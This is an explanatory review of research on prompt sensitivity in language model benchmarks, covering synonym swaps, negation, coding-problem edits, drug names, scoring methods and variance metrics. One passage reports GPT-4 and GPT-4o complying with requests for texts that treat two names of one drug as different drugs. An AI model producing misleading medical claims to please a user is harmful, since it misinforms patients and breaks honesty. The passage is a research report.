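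For *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts for tests on film reviews, general questions and pairs of sentences. Some prompts varied the grammar, as in "Do you find this movie review positive?" and "Tell me if you find this movie review positive", and others replaced a word with a synonym. The team also ran each test with no instruction. They describe adding a line such as "Choices: yes or no? Answer:" to every prompt, so a model given no instruction presumably still had the text, the options and a cue to answer.

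One of the tests was ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options each. LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta without instruction tuning, scored 75.0% with no instruction. It averaged 76.16% with ten instructions that contained the word "correct", and 76.10%, 75.93% and 75.85% when "right", "proper" and "appropriate" replaced that word. The standard deviation of these four averages is 0.13 points. Deleting the whole instruction lowered the model's score by only about a point, but a tester who calculated only the standard deviation would probably call the model very robust to synonyms.

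OPT-IML 1.3b, a smaller model with instruction tuning, had a similarly low spread for a different reason. On SST, a test of whether film reviews are positive, the team replaced "review" in the instruction with words such as "appraisal" and "critique". The model's average accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Without an instruction, its accuracy fell to 12.8%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model must still have distinguished good reviews from bad ones but swapped "yes" and "no". The rest of the prompt didn't specify what "yes" meant.

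| Model and test | Accuracy with no instruction | Average accuracy with different synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30b, ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 73.1–76.4% |
| LLaMA 30b, SST | 83.2% | 81.6–84.4% |
| LLaMA 30b, IMDB | 72.8% | 92.0–93.0% |
| OPT-IML 1.3b, SST | 12.8% | 92.5–93.3% |
| OPT-IML 1.3b, IMDB | 93.0% | 88.0–93.2% |
| OPT-IML 30b, SST | 37.0% | 92.2–93.2% |

IMDB also tests models on film reviews, but its texts are longer. OPT-IML 1.3b did as well on it without an instruction as with one, whereas LLaMA 30b scored about 20 points lower without one. A tester therefore can't conclude from one data set that a model is insensitive to instructions in general, or even that it is insensitive on another data set with the same task.

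LLaMA's 75.0% is an imprecise estimate. Leidinger and colleagues describe using 500 items for each prompt, but many of LLaMA's scores on ARC-Easy are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that they come from only 96 items. "Answer the question", for example, scored 79.17%, which is 76 out of 96, and 75.0% would be 72 out of 96. With 96 items, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 96), or 4.4 points, so the model's accuracy without an instruction could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 84%. That range rules out a collapse like OPT-IML's on SST, but an instruction could still help or harm accuracy by several points.

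LLaMA's score did depend partly on the instruction. It was 78.4% with "Could you select the correct answer" and 69.6% with "Could you tell me which answer is correct". When synonyms replaced "correct", the score stayed between 78.4% and 79.9% for the first sentence and between 68.8% and 71.3% for the second. The form of the sentence mattered much more than the choice of synonym. A low spread over synonyms for one word is evidence about the effect of that word, but other parts of the instruction may have a large effect.

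### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

A tester can also replace an instruction with irrelevant or misleading text instead of deleting it. Webson and Pavlick (2021) did this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using a task in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second. Of their more than 30 templates, some described the task properly, some contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, and some asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news.

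Most of the models learned the task from between 4 and 256 examples. All of them, including the largest GPT-3, learned about as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. But the examples reveal the task. A person who had seen 32 solved examples might also disregard an irrelevant remark about soup stock, so this result alone is weak evidence that the models would ignore an instruction they needed.

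Their results without examples are more convincing. T0++, which was instruction-tuned on many tasks but not this one, scored 78% both when the template asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" Experts had written the sentences and all of them were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ seems to have recognized a familiar kind of sentence pair and judged whether one implied the other, whatever the question was. It still scored 72% when the template contained a remark about how annoying inflections are instead of a question.

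Even so, T0++ was the only model in the study whose accuracy without examples differed significantly between the proper instructions and every other category of template, so it is not insensitive to instructions in general. A smaller version, T0 3B, did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. Webson and Pavlick granted that instruction tuning had made accuracy less variable, but described T0 as "somewhat too robust".

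They also considered whether the models were ignoring the templates altogether, and rejected this because most models learned more slowly when given only the two sentences. This shows that the extra text had some effect, but not that the models used its meaning, since an irrelevant remark helped as much as an instruction. Changing the punctuation also had a large effect when the remark was irrelevant.

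The answer words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 examples, the model ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points lower when "no" meant "implied" and "yes" meant "not implied" than when the two words had their usual roles. T0 3B learned faster when the template asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and the answers were "yes" and "no" than when the template gave a proper instruction and the answers were "cat" and "dog". The words "yes" and "no" were a cue to the task, and rewording the instruction would not have removed that cue.

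### Negated sentences and altered questions

Researchers were already changing the meaning of prompts to test models in the time of BERT and LAMA. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted words such as "not" into LAMA's sentences. The larger BERT model completed "Birds can" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot". On the largest group of Wikidata facts, its top answer was the same with and without the negation 45.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% for one version of ELMo, an older model.

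Some of these items are hard to judge, because a negated sentence about a person's birthplace has thousands of right completions and a masked model could not decline to answer. Repeating "Moscow" for someone born there is still wrong. Kassner and Schütze also compared the effect of adding "not" with the effect of changing the subject, as in "Einstein born in" and "Newton born in". In most parts of the test, changing the subject altered the ranking of the answers more than adding "not" did. A model can therefore pass a test in which the tester swaps diseases and still ignore whether the question is about symptoms that a disease has or does not have. The failure was not inevitable, since BERT learned to classify negated sentences perfectly in a small artificial language when trained to do so.

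Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, call a model undersensitive if it keeps its answer after a change in meaning that should have altered it. In one example, the larger BERT model read a passage about a fort and correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to. When the team replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer, and the probability it assigned to that answer rose from 98% to 99%. BERT's training had included unanswerable questions, so it could have replied that there was no answer.

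Welbl and colleagues' program searched for altered questions that raised BERT's confidence in its original answer. By swapping ordinary words, it found at least one for up to 95% of the questions. This is a worst-case figure, because the program could try thousands of alterations per question. Many of the successful alterations were also flawed: in a sample of 100, the team judged only 51% to be well-formed questions that needed a different answer. Swapping names worked for fewer questions, though still more than half, and 84% of a sample of those alterations were valid.

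### Stable formats and reversed statements

Applying both kinds of edit to the same models can show whether those that keep their answers when a prompt's meaning stays the same also change them correctly when the meaning changes. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, using 693 statements from psychological questionnaires. They asked models whether they agreed with each statement, with "Yes" or "No" as the reply, and then changed the spacing and punctuation of the prompt.

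For all four FLAN-T5 models, an instruction-tuned family from Google, the share of unchanged answers was 1.00 when one or two spaces replaced the line break after each colon. The models were a little less consistent under other changes. When "Answer:" became "Answer?", the share ranged from 0.80 for the smallest model to 0.96 for the largest.

The team then reversed the statements, so a consistent model would have to switch its answer. "Poor people often lack a competitive drive to get ahead" became "Poor people do not lack a competitive drive to get ahead" in one version and "Poor people have a competitive drive to get ahead" in another. Ten of the 15 models switched their answers about half the time or less. The five that did better on both versions included the two larger FLAN-T5 models but not the two smaller ones. Perfect stability when the spacing changed therefore did not distinguish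 the FLAN-T5 models that handled reversal fairly well from those that did not.

BLOOMZ-1B1, from another family, resembles the "pain" model described earlier. It kept at least 95% of its answers under every change of format, but seldom switched its answer when the statement was reversed. Shu and colleagues suggested that it gave the same answer whatever the prompt. On the reversal test, a model that always replied "Yes" would score 0, and one that replied at random would score about 0.5.

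A low score on reversed statements does not always mean that a model is insensitive, because some pairs are not exact opposites. Someone who thinks that poor people occasionally lack drive could reject both "often lack" and "do not lack". All the models did worse on reversals without a negative word. They may have partly learned to switch their answers when "not" appears, which would improve their scores on reversals that contain it without much understanding of the statement.

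### Flipping a word in a programming problem

Changing one word in a programming exercise can require a different program, and a tester can run the program to see what it does. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) used 50 exercises from the website LeetCode, each with its own tests. They deleted words from the descriptions, replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, or flipped a key word, for example from "max" to "min". They applied up to ten edits of one kind, each on top of the previous ones.

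The prompt also contained starter code that named the function to write. Ismailov and Asanova tried both the original name and the neutral name "solved". Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 11,853 programs, although the three with extended reasoning took only some of the tests. The researchers then ran every program on the original exercise's tests.

| Edit to the description | Passed the original tests, original function name | Passed the original tests, neutral name |
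|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Technical terms inserted | 56% | 46% |
| Key word flipped | 46% | 34% |

A program that still passed after a flip counted as the model falling back on the familiar solution, and a failure counted as a reaction to the new wording. By that standard, the models reacted to a flipped word in about 54% of cases with the original function name.

A program that fails the original tests after an edit may be wrong rather than adapted to the edit. The models failed 8–15% of the exercises before any edit. If they also failed those exercises afterwards, then a flip led to new failures on only 46–50% of the exercises they had previously solved, and some of the failing programs may have solved neither the old problem nor the new one. To separate the cases, a tester would have to write new tests for each altered exercise. A program that passed the new tests would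 have adapted, one that passed the old tests would have ignored the edit, and one that passed neither would be wrong. Ismailov and Asanova recommend grading programs on the altered task.

The 54% also covers up to ten successive edits, not just one changed word. By the tenth edit, most models without extended reasoning passed less than 30% of the time, so the first few edits must have had a smaller effect than the average. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to substitute one word so that the exercise changed subtly and the old solution would no longer pass, but their instructions did not mention "max" or "min". Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of the new exercises may still have been compatible with the old tests. In those cases, a program that passed may have been right.

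The effect of the function name is similarly hard to interpret. If the description asks for the smallest profit but the function is called "maxProfit", the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name is still using part of the prompt. With the neutral name, the share of programs that passed after a flip fell from 46% to 34%, which suggests that the original name had been a cue for the familiar solution. However, the neutral name lowered the pass rate even more, from 85% to 65%, when the researchers had only deleted words. Deletion gives a model no new task to adapt to, so losing the information in the name must have made some programs worse. That loss may also explain part of the 12-point fall after a flip, and in the researchers' own step-by-step analysis the gap is only 3 to 6 points.

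They report that the models passed 85% of the time even after losing 90% of the description. Their method section specifies that each step deleted 10% of the words that remained, so ten steps would leave

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

or 35% of the words. It would take 22 steps to get down to 10%. If each step instead deleted 10% of the original length, nine steps would be enough, but that is not the procedure they describe. In either case the starter code stayed intact, and an experienced programmer might also recognize a well-known exercise from the function's name and a third of its description.

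Some of the failures on technical terms are doubtful too. One exercise asks how many segments a string has, where a segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. The edits replaced "characters" with "glyphs", "graphemes" and finally "morphemes". Every model still split the string at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova counted as a failure to adapt. But the number of segments is the same whether we call their contents characters or glyphs, so the old program was a reasonable solution to at least some of the new versions.

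After a flip, programs that passed the original tests are better evidence than programs that failed them. If the edit really reversed the task, a program that still met the old requirements had not adapted, which is hard to explain as random error. About a third of the programs passed even with a neutral function name. Extended reasoning did not help. After a flip, models that used it passed the original tests 1.6 points more often than the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the test with technical terms, the models' written explanations often changed considerably, but more than half of the explanations that changed most came with programs that passed the original tests. A tester who compared only the explanations would have thought the models had responded to the edits.

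### Tests from 2026

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) gives some evidence that names can trigger a memorized solution. It lists reasons why rewording an exercise sometimes led to better code. In some cases, renaming variables, such as "s" to "seq", apparently kept a model from reproducing a wrong solution it had memorized. In others, replacing "graph" with "network" led it to use a standard algorithm instead of the problem-specific shortcut it had used before. These explanations cover individual successes, so they don't establish how often models rely on such cues.

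Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, avoided the main weakness of the LeetCode study by working out the right answer after every edit. They translated logic puzzles into formulas and changed one operator at a time, for example from "greater than" to "less than". A solver, a program that derives the consequences of formulas, then calculated the new answer, and a language model rewrote the English sentence to match the new formula. In a puzzle about books on a shelf, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" might have "right" changed to "left".

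In one experiment, researchers made several edits in a row to puzzles, keeping only edits that left the correct answer unchanged. On a set of puzzles called FOLIO, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had an accuracy of 81.20% before the edits and 82.05% after one edit and after two. Those figures fit 95 and then 96 right answers out of 117. Although accuracy barely changed, the model switched from right to wrong on some puzzles and from wrong to right on others. The method also makes the average look steadier than it is, because when a puzzle had no valid second edit, the researchers reused the model's answer to the original version. Later averages could therefore include many answers that no edit had affected.

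Unlike synonym substitutions, these edits change what a sentence means and leave only the answer to the puzzle the same. A model that reasons correctly should keep its answer, but so should one that has memorized the original puzzle and ignores the new sentence. Thatikonda and colleagues therefore also made single edits that changed the right answer. The models behaved inconsistently whatever their size or family, sometimes adapting correctly to an edit but often failing to follow its logical consequences. All the models tested were open ones with at most 27 billion parameters, much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the best current models could make this mistake considerably less often.

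## When high variance does not show a fragile model

A large spread in accuracy is evidence that a model is fragile only if every rewording keeps the meaning of the question and the scoring accepts right answers in any form. If either condition fails, the score can change even when the model makes no mistake.

| Why the score changes | Example | Is the model at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognize a name | It gives fever as a symptom of "influenza" but itching as a symptom of "grippe", an old name for the same disease | Yes |
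| The scoring rejects a right answer | It answers "fever" for "influenza" and "high temperature" for "flu", but the list of right answers has only "fever" | No |
| The new name means something else | The tester replaces "gout" with "arthritis", and the model's answer changes from allopurinol, a gout drug, to ibuprofen | No |

All three can lower the accuracy of one run and so raise the standard deviation. The number alone can't show which of them happened.

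### Right answers in the wrong form

A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options and count the most probable one as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this method, along with strict matching of written answers, had made models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. They tested seven models on six data sets with 12 templates each. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the way they asked for a reply, but the questions stayed the same. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged whether each written reply matched the right answer.

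The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions. With probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, and the standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, its average was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so with the worst template the probabilities must have contained almost no information about what the model would have written. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 1.7 is more likely.)

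The ranking of the four open models on ARC-Challenge also became more consistent, with its average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.96 with either method because the scoring software could recognize equivalent formulas. The trouble was therefore rigid scoring, not automatic scoring in general.

Hua and colleagues' human check supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew from it. For each data set, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong, which they took as evidence that templates hardly matter. But on the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, this happened on 14% of the questions even though the standard deviation of its accuracy was only half a point, so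 gains and losses must have canceled out. Better scoring removed most of the spread in the averages, but some instability in individual answers was real.

Probability scoring also depends on the wording of the options. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on English documents and another on Spanish translations of the same documents, so both had seen the same facts. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the English model with 3 billion parameters scored 37.3% and its Spanish counterpart 33.5%. The team then applied a method called ParaEval, in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five more phrasings of every option. The score of option i is that of its most probable phrasing:

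sᵢ = max log P(aᵢⱼ | q), over all phrasings j

Here q is the question and aᵢⱼ is the jth phrasing of option i. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right option, "arthralgia", and 0.10 to a wrong option, "fever". Ordinary scoring marks the model wrong. If it assigns 0.20 to "joint pain", another phrasing of "arthralgia", and no more than 0.10 to any phrasing of "fever", ParaEval marks it right. On MMLU, the gap between the two 3-billion-parameter models shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5.

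Translation might have lost some of the facts, but a comparison within English gave a similar result. Janeiro and colleagues trained another model on English text translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy, the easier science set, and ParaEval reduced the gap to 0.1.

ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. The smallest English model's score on ARC-Easy fell from 72.3% to 70.5% because ParaEval also gave the wrong options their best phrasing. In one run, 102 of the model's answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. The original wording had evidently helped the model on some questions by making wrong options easy to dismiss.

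Whether this sensitivity is an artifact depends on what the tester wants to know. Taking the maximum tests whether a model knows a fact in at least one wording. The gap between the 3-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge was 6.0 points when Janeiro and colleagues averaged over the phrasings, and 0.5 when they took the maximum. A hospital whose doctors write "arthralgia" may care more about the average, since a model that does well only with "joint pain" has a real weakness there.

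### Judges have prompts too

The verdicts of a model that judges answers may also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judging models on a range of tasks, using the original instructions and four rewordings. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when the judges ran five times with the same instructions, but it averaged 0.40 across the rewordings. People who rated answers using the same rewordings reached 0.80.

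The rewordings could also change how the models ranked. When a judge rated the correctness of four models' answers to questions from the data set SQuAD v2, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between instructions. However, each ranking used only 100 answers per task, and models of similar quality swap places easily in a sample that small. For one of the conversation tasks, the ranking never changed.

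These results weaken *Flaw or Artifact?* less than they might seem to. Hua and colleagues varied the prompts given to the tested models but used one basic judging prompt, so harsh or lenient wording in that prompt would tend to shift all 12 scores together. Their judge also had an easier task, because it was given the right answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched, whereas Subasic and colleagues' judges rated correctness on a five-point scale. On yes-or-no judgments, verdicts under their original instructions matched the majority verdict in 94.7% of cases. One judge, GPT-oss-120B, was also fairly consistent on correctness, with a kappa of 0.85.

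The choice of judge can still affect the measured spread. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own replies.

### Synonyms that change the question

Drug names show how easily an automatic substitution can go wrong. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a test called RABBITS by swapping brand and generic drug names in medical exam questions. They started from a public drug vocabulary that linked 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brands. Their first automatic replacements turned "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", replaced intravenous drugs with brands of creams, and introduced veterinary products. Some drug names, such as "insulin" and "calcium",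 also name substances in the body.

Physicians on the team chose one brand for each of 525 generic drugs, reviewed the rewritten questions and removed those that had become ambiguous or inconsistent. That left 726 questions from two exam collections. Without this review, a model might have lost points because it was sensitive to a flaw in a question.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, relied on automatic controls in a much larger test. They ran 23 models on about 15,900 MMLU questions, 1,000 SQuAD questions (whose answers are phrases in a passage) and AMEGA's 135 open questions about clinical cases. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each item twice, once with synonyms and once by changing the grammar but not the words. It was instructed to preserve the meaning and leave technical terms alone. It also had to list every substitution and, on SQuAD, keep the answer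 phrase unchanged. The paper describes no human review of the rewrites.

Synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, compared with 1.64 for changes in grammar. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, they lowered the score by 1.25 points. On SQuAD, the average fall was about 4.2 points when an answer had to match exactly, but only about 1.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning. We would expect a smaller fall on that measure because it gives partial credit, but some of the answers marked wrong were probably near matches.

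One of the paper's examples shows a weakness in the controls. The right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow was "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The rewritten version changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and changed one of the wrong options, the technical term "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". A good student could still find the right answer here, but other questions may have become impossible to answer.

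We can estimate how much damaged questions could explain. Suppose that a share d of the MMLU questions became unanswerable, so that a model could only guess among four options. A model whose original accuracy was A would then lose

d × (A − 25%)

GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.1% and lost 9.7 points, which gives d = 16%. Across the eight models that scored at least 80%, d ranges from 15% to 17%, compared with 17% to 24% for the eight that scored between 57% and 70%. If the rewriting damaged the same questions for every model, it can hardly have damaged more than about 15% of them, and the weaker models must have lost additional points by handling valid synonyms badly. The true share could be much lower, since the strong models may have failed on valid synonyms too. Reviewing a few hundred of the rewritten questions could settle this.

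The same calculation casts doubt on Kostić and colleagues' conclusion that larger models were less robust on MMLU. They based it on the finding that larger models lost more points (a correlation of 0.84), but small models had fewer points above chance to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about as well as guessing, and lost 0.9 points. The strongest models lost a smaller share of their advantage over guessing than the middling ones did. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose fewer points even without this adjustment.

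Synonyms changed the rankings less than the scores. Kendall's rank correlation between the original and reworded rankings was 0.98 on MMLU, which means that only about 1% of pairs of models swapped places. It was 0.93 on SQuAD, where GPT-4.1-Nano dropped from 8th to 12th, and 0.89 on AMEGA. MMLU had both the largest fall in accuracy and the most stable ranking. Damaged questions would produce this pattern, but models with similar training might also fail on the same valid synonyms.

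### Brand names and generic names

RABBITS is the closest later counterpart to Sung and colleagues' test, because it replaces one name for a thing with another. It is also better controlled because of the physicians' review. When brand names replaced generic ones, accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models, by about 4 points on average. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4o's fell from 90.4% to 87.4%.

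Replacing the names in the test raised Gemini 1 Pro's score from 69.4% to 73.4% and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 4.5 points. With only two versions of a test, the standard deviation is half the difference between the scores, whichever is higher. It was 2.0 points for Gemini 1 Pro and 2.2 for Claude 3 Opus, so it doesn't show whether the new names helped or hurt a model. Leidinger and colleagues also found that unusual synonyms in an instruction can raise accuracy.

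When Gallifant and colleagues asked the larger models directly to match brand names to generic names, the models were right more than 97% of the time, so a failure to recognize the brands does not fully explain the falls. The team suspected that the models had memorized the exam questions, so they searched for them in Dolma, a public collection of training text. They found 99% of the test questions from one exam collection, MedQA, but only 34% from the other, MedMCQA. If memorized wording were the main cause, we might expect a larger fall on MedQA, but most models fell further on MedMCQA.

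High variance may also come from differences in how often a model has seen each name. In Dolma, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model may have seen a brand name often enough to match it with its generic name, but not often enough to connect it with side effects and doses.

Generic names also contain clues that brand names lack. Drugs ending in "-cillin" are antibiotics related to penicillin, and those ending in "-olol" are beta blockers. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, attached real endings to invented stems to make names such as "dimicillin", and found that models often treated the results as real drugs of the matching class. They then took 653 real drugs and replaced the stem, the ending or both with nonsense. For each drug, they calculated how much of the model's performance came from the ending alone:

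affix score = (p_ending − p_nonsense) / (p_real − p_nonsense)

Each p is the probability that the model assigns to the drug's correct definition when only the ending of its name is kept, when none of the name is kept, or when all of it is kept. If these are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is (0.8 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 0.83. The published score averages this over ten sets of nonsense parts. Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending for 206 of the 653 drugs and on the whole name for 157. For another 250, the real name had no reliable effect.

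Replacing "propranolol" with its brand name "Inderal" keeps the meaning but removes a clue to the drug's class. A medical student might lose points for the same reason. A fall in accuracy would show that the model had learned little about the drug beyond its class, which is more a gap in knowledge than a weakness with synonyms. Mo and colleagues did not test brand names, so it is unknown how much this effect contributed to the RABBITS results.

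Some of the fall may still come from a real failure to use knowledge of synonyms. In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked models for texts that treated two names for one drug as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied in all 50 cases, although they could match such names almost perfectly. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, each model refused and gave the right reason in 47 of the 50. They probably complied partly because they tend to do as users ask, which matters less in an exam question.

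### Chance in tests of behavior

Many models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature, so their answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical instructions at a temperature of 0.7, their judges' kappa was only 0.39. A tester who changed the wording every time at that setting could easily have blamed the wording for all of the variation.

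This can be a serious problem in tests of behavior, such as whether a model lies or flatters its user, if they use only a few scenarios. Suppose a model gives an honest reply half the time, however the tester phrases the question. If the tester collects four replies to each wording, the share of honest replies will have a standard deviation across wordings of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25

or 25 points, from chance alone. With 20 replies per wording it would still be 11 points. One rewording may then appear to make a model more honest and another less, and the next model or the next test may show the opposite.

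The variances from wording and chance add up, so the tester can repeat each prompt to estimate the chance variance and subtract it from the total. If the standard deviation across wordings is 30 points and chance accounts for 25, wording accounts for √(30² − 25²), or about 17. That estimate is rough when the tester has only a few wordings, but it is better than attributing all 30 points to wording.

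### How much of the variance belongs to current models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separated several kinds of edit that other studies combine. The table gives the points a model lost under the worst edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Context added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
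| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Llama 3.1 8B looks very fragile when the tester adds characters but perfectly steady when the tester paraphrases. Paraphrasing is the change most like swapping synonyms, and it did the least harm to every model here except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

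Kostić and colleagues also ran their synonym test on two of these models. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.1. The models were the same and both teams meant to preserve the meaning, so most of the difference must come from the tests. The most likely reason is that Kostić and colleagues replaced many more words, including technical terms in the answer options.

Romanou and colleagues also report that edits account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They split the variance of right and wrong answers into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from edits changing the result on the same question. The second part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the quantity that limits synonym variance. How often results differ for a given share depends on the model's accuracy. If edits account for half of the variance,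 two randomly chosen versions of a question give different results 9% of the time when the model averages 90% accuracy, and 25% of the time when it averages 50%. The reported figure also covers typos and added characters, and it includes chance variation because the team ran each prompt only once. They describe it as an upper bound.

For recent chat models, a standard deviation of many points across reworded templates or questions probably reflects the test more than the model. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on ARC-Challenge with a judge that accepted right answers in any form, and all seven had standard deviations of 2 points or less. Changes in individual answers are harder to attribute to the test. When people marked the replies by hand, the template changed the result on 12% to 48% of the questions, depending on the data set, and Faghih and colleagues found changes within that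 range for GPT-4.1.

Names are a less settled case. The drops of 3 to 7 points for strong models on RABBITS remained after the physicians' review, so bad synonyms can't explain most of them, but the models date from 2024 and some of their scores are odd. GPT-3.5 scored 97.3% on the original questions, well ahead of GPT-4o, which suggests a problem with scoring or memorized answers. A tester who repeats the experiment on newer models could read the questions whose results changed and assign each one to a cause. GPT-4o's net loss was only 21 questions out of 726, so one physician could probably review every changed result, even if some gains offset further losses.

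## Measuring stability and responsiveness together

Kunievsky and Evans combine meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits in a single calculation. They use the word "intent" for what a user wants from a model, and they write their two conditions for understanding it as follows:

1. If prompts p and q express the same intent, then π(· | p) = π(· | q).
2. If p and q express different intents, then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q).

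Here π(· | p) is the probability distribution of the model's responses to prompt p. The first condition is robustness in the narrow sense. The second excludes a model that answers "pain" for every disease.

Kunievsky and Evans give each response a value, such as the number it contains, and compare the values. Requiring identical text would be too strict, because a model that answers "three" to one wording and "3" to another has not changed its answer.

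The second condition allows a good model to name fever for both influenza and malaria, because under their definition two prompts have the same intent if the user should expect the same distribution of responses to both. For example, asking whether a fair coin will land heads has the same intent as asking whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive, if the model has to reply 1 or 0 in each case. A tester who swaps diseases can avoid this overlap by choosing diseases with different right answers.

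### Splitting the variance

The calculation divides the variance of the response values v into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

E stands for an average, I for the intent and p for the prompt. The first part measures how far the average response moves from one intent to another, the second how far it moves between wordings of the same intent, and the third how much responses vary when the tester repeats the same prompt. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to 1: intent sensitivity (IS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty (MU). Kunievsky and Evans then combine them into two summary scores, the meaningful variability share (MVS) and the intent comprehension index (ICI):

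MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

Suppose a tester asks how many days after infection the symptoms of a disease appear. The right answer is about two days for influenza and about two weeks for chickenpox. The tester uses two wordings, A and B, and collects two responses to each prompt. Here are the results for five made-up models:

| Model | Influenza, A / B | Chickenpox, A / B | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
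|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1, 3 / 3, 5 | 11, 13 / 13, 15 | 92.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.94 |
| Led by the wording | 5, 7 / 9, 11 | 5, 7 / 9, 11 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Mixed up | 11, 13 / 13, 15 | 1, 3 / 3, 5 | 92.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.94 |
| Constant | 7, 7 / 7, 7 | 7, 7 / 7, 7 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Nearly constant | 7, 7 / 7, 7 | 8, 8 / 8, 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

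The informed model's eight responses average 8 days, with a variance of 27. Its averages for the two diseases, 3 and 13, are each 5 days from 8, which contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. For each disease, the averages for the two wordings are 1 day either side of the disease's average, which contributes 1. The two responses to each prompt are 1 day either side of their average, which contributes another 1. IS is therefore 25/27, and the other two shares are 1/27 each.

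With only two responses per prompt, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small between wordings, and this simple calculation would count it as an effect of wording. Kunievsky and Evans reduce the problem by collecting 25 responses per prompt and fitting a statistical model that estimates the three variances together.

### One answer to everything

For the constant model, every part of the variance is zero, so each share is zero divided by zero. Kunievsky and Evans warn that the shares for numerical answers can become unstable or undefined, which is one reason they ask questions with a range of plausible answers. For categorical answers, their procedure sets all three shares to zero. They also acknowledge that when answers are scored as right or wrong, a model that is always right or always wrong leaves no variation to explain, so the method can't show whether the model responds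 to intent.

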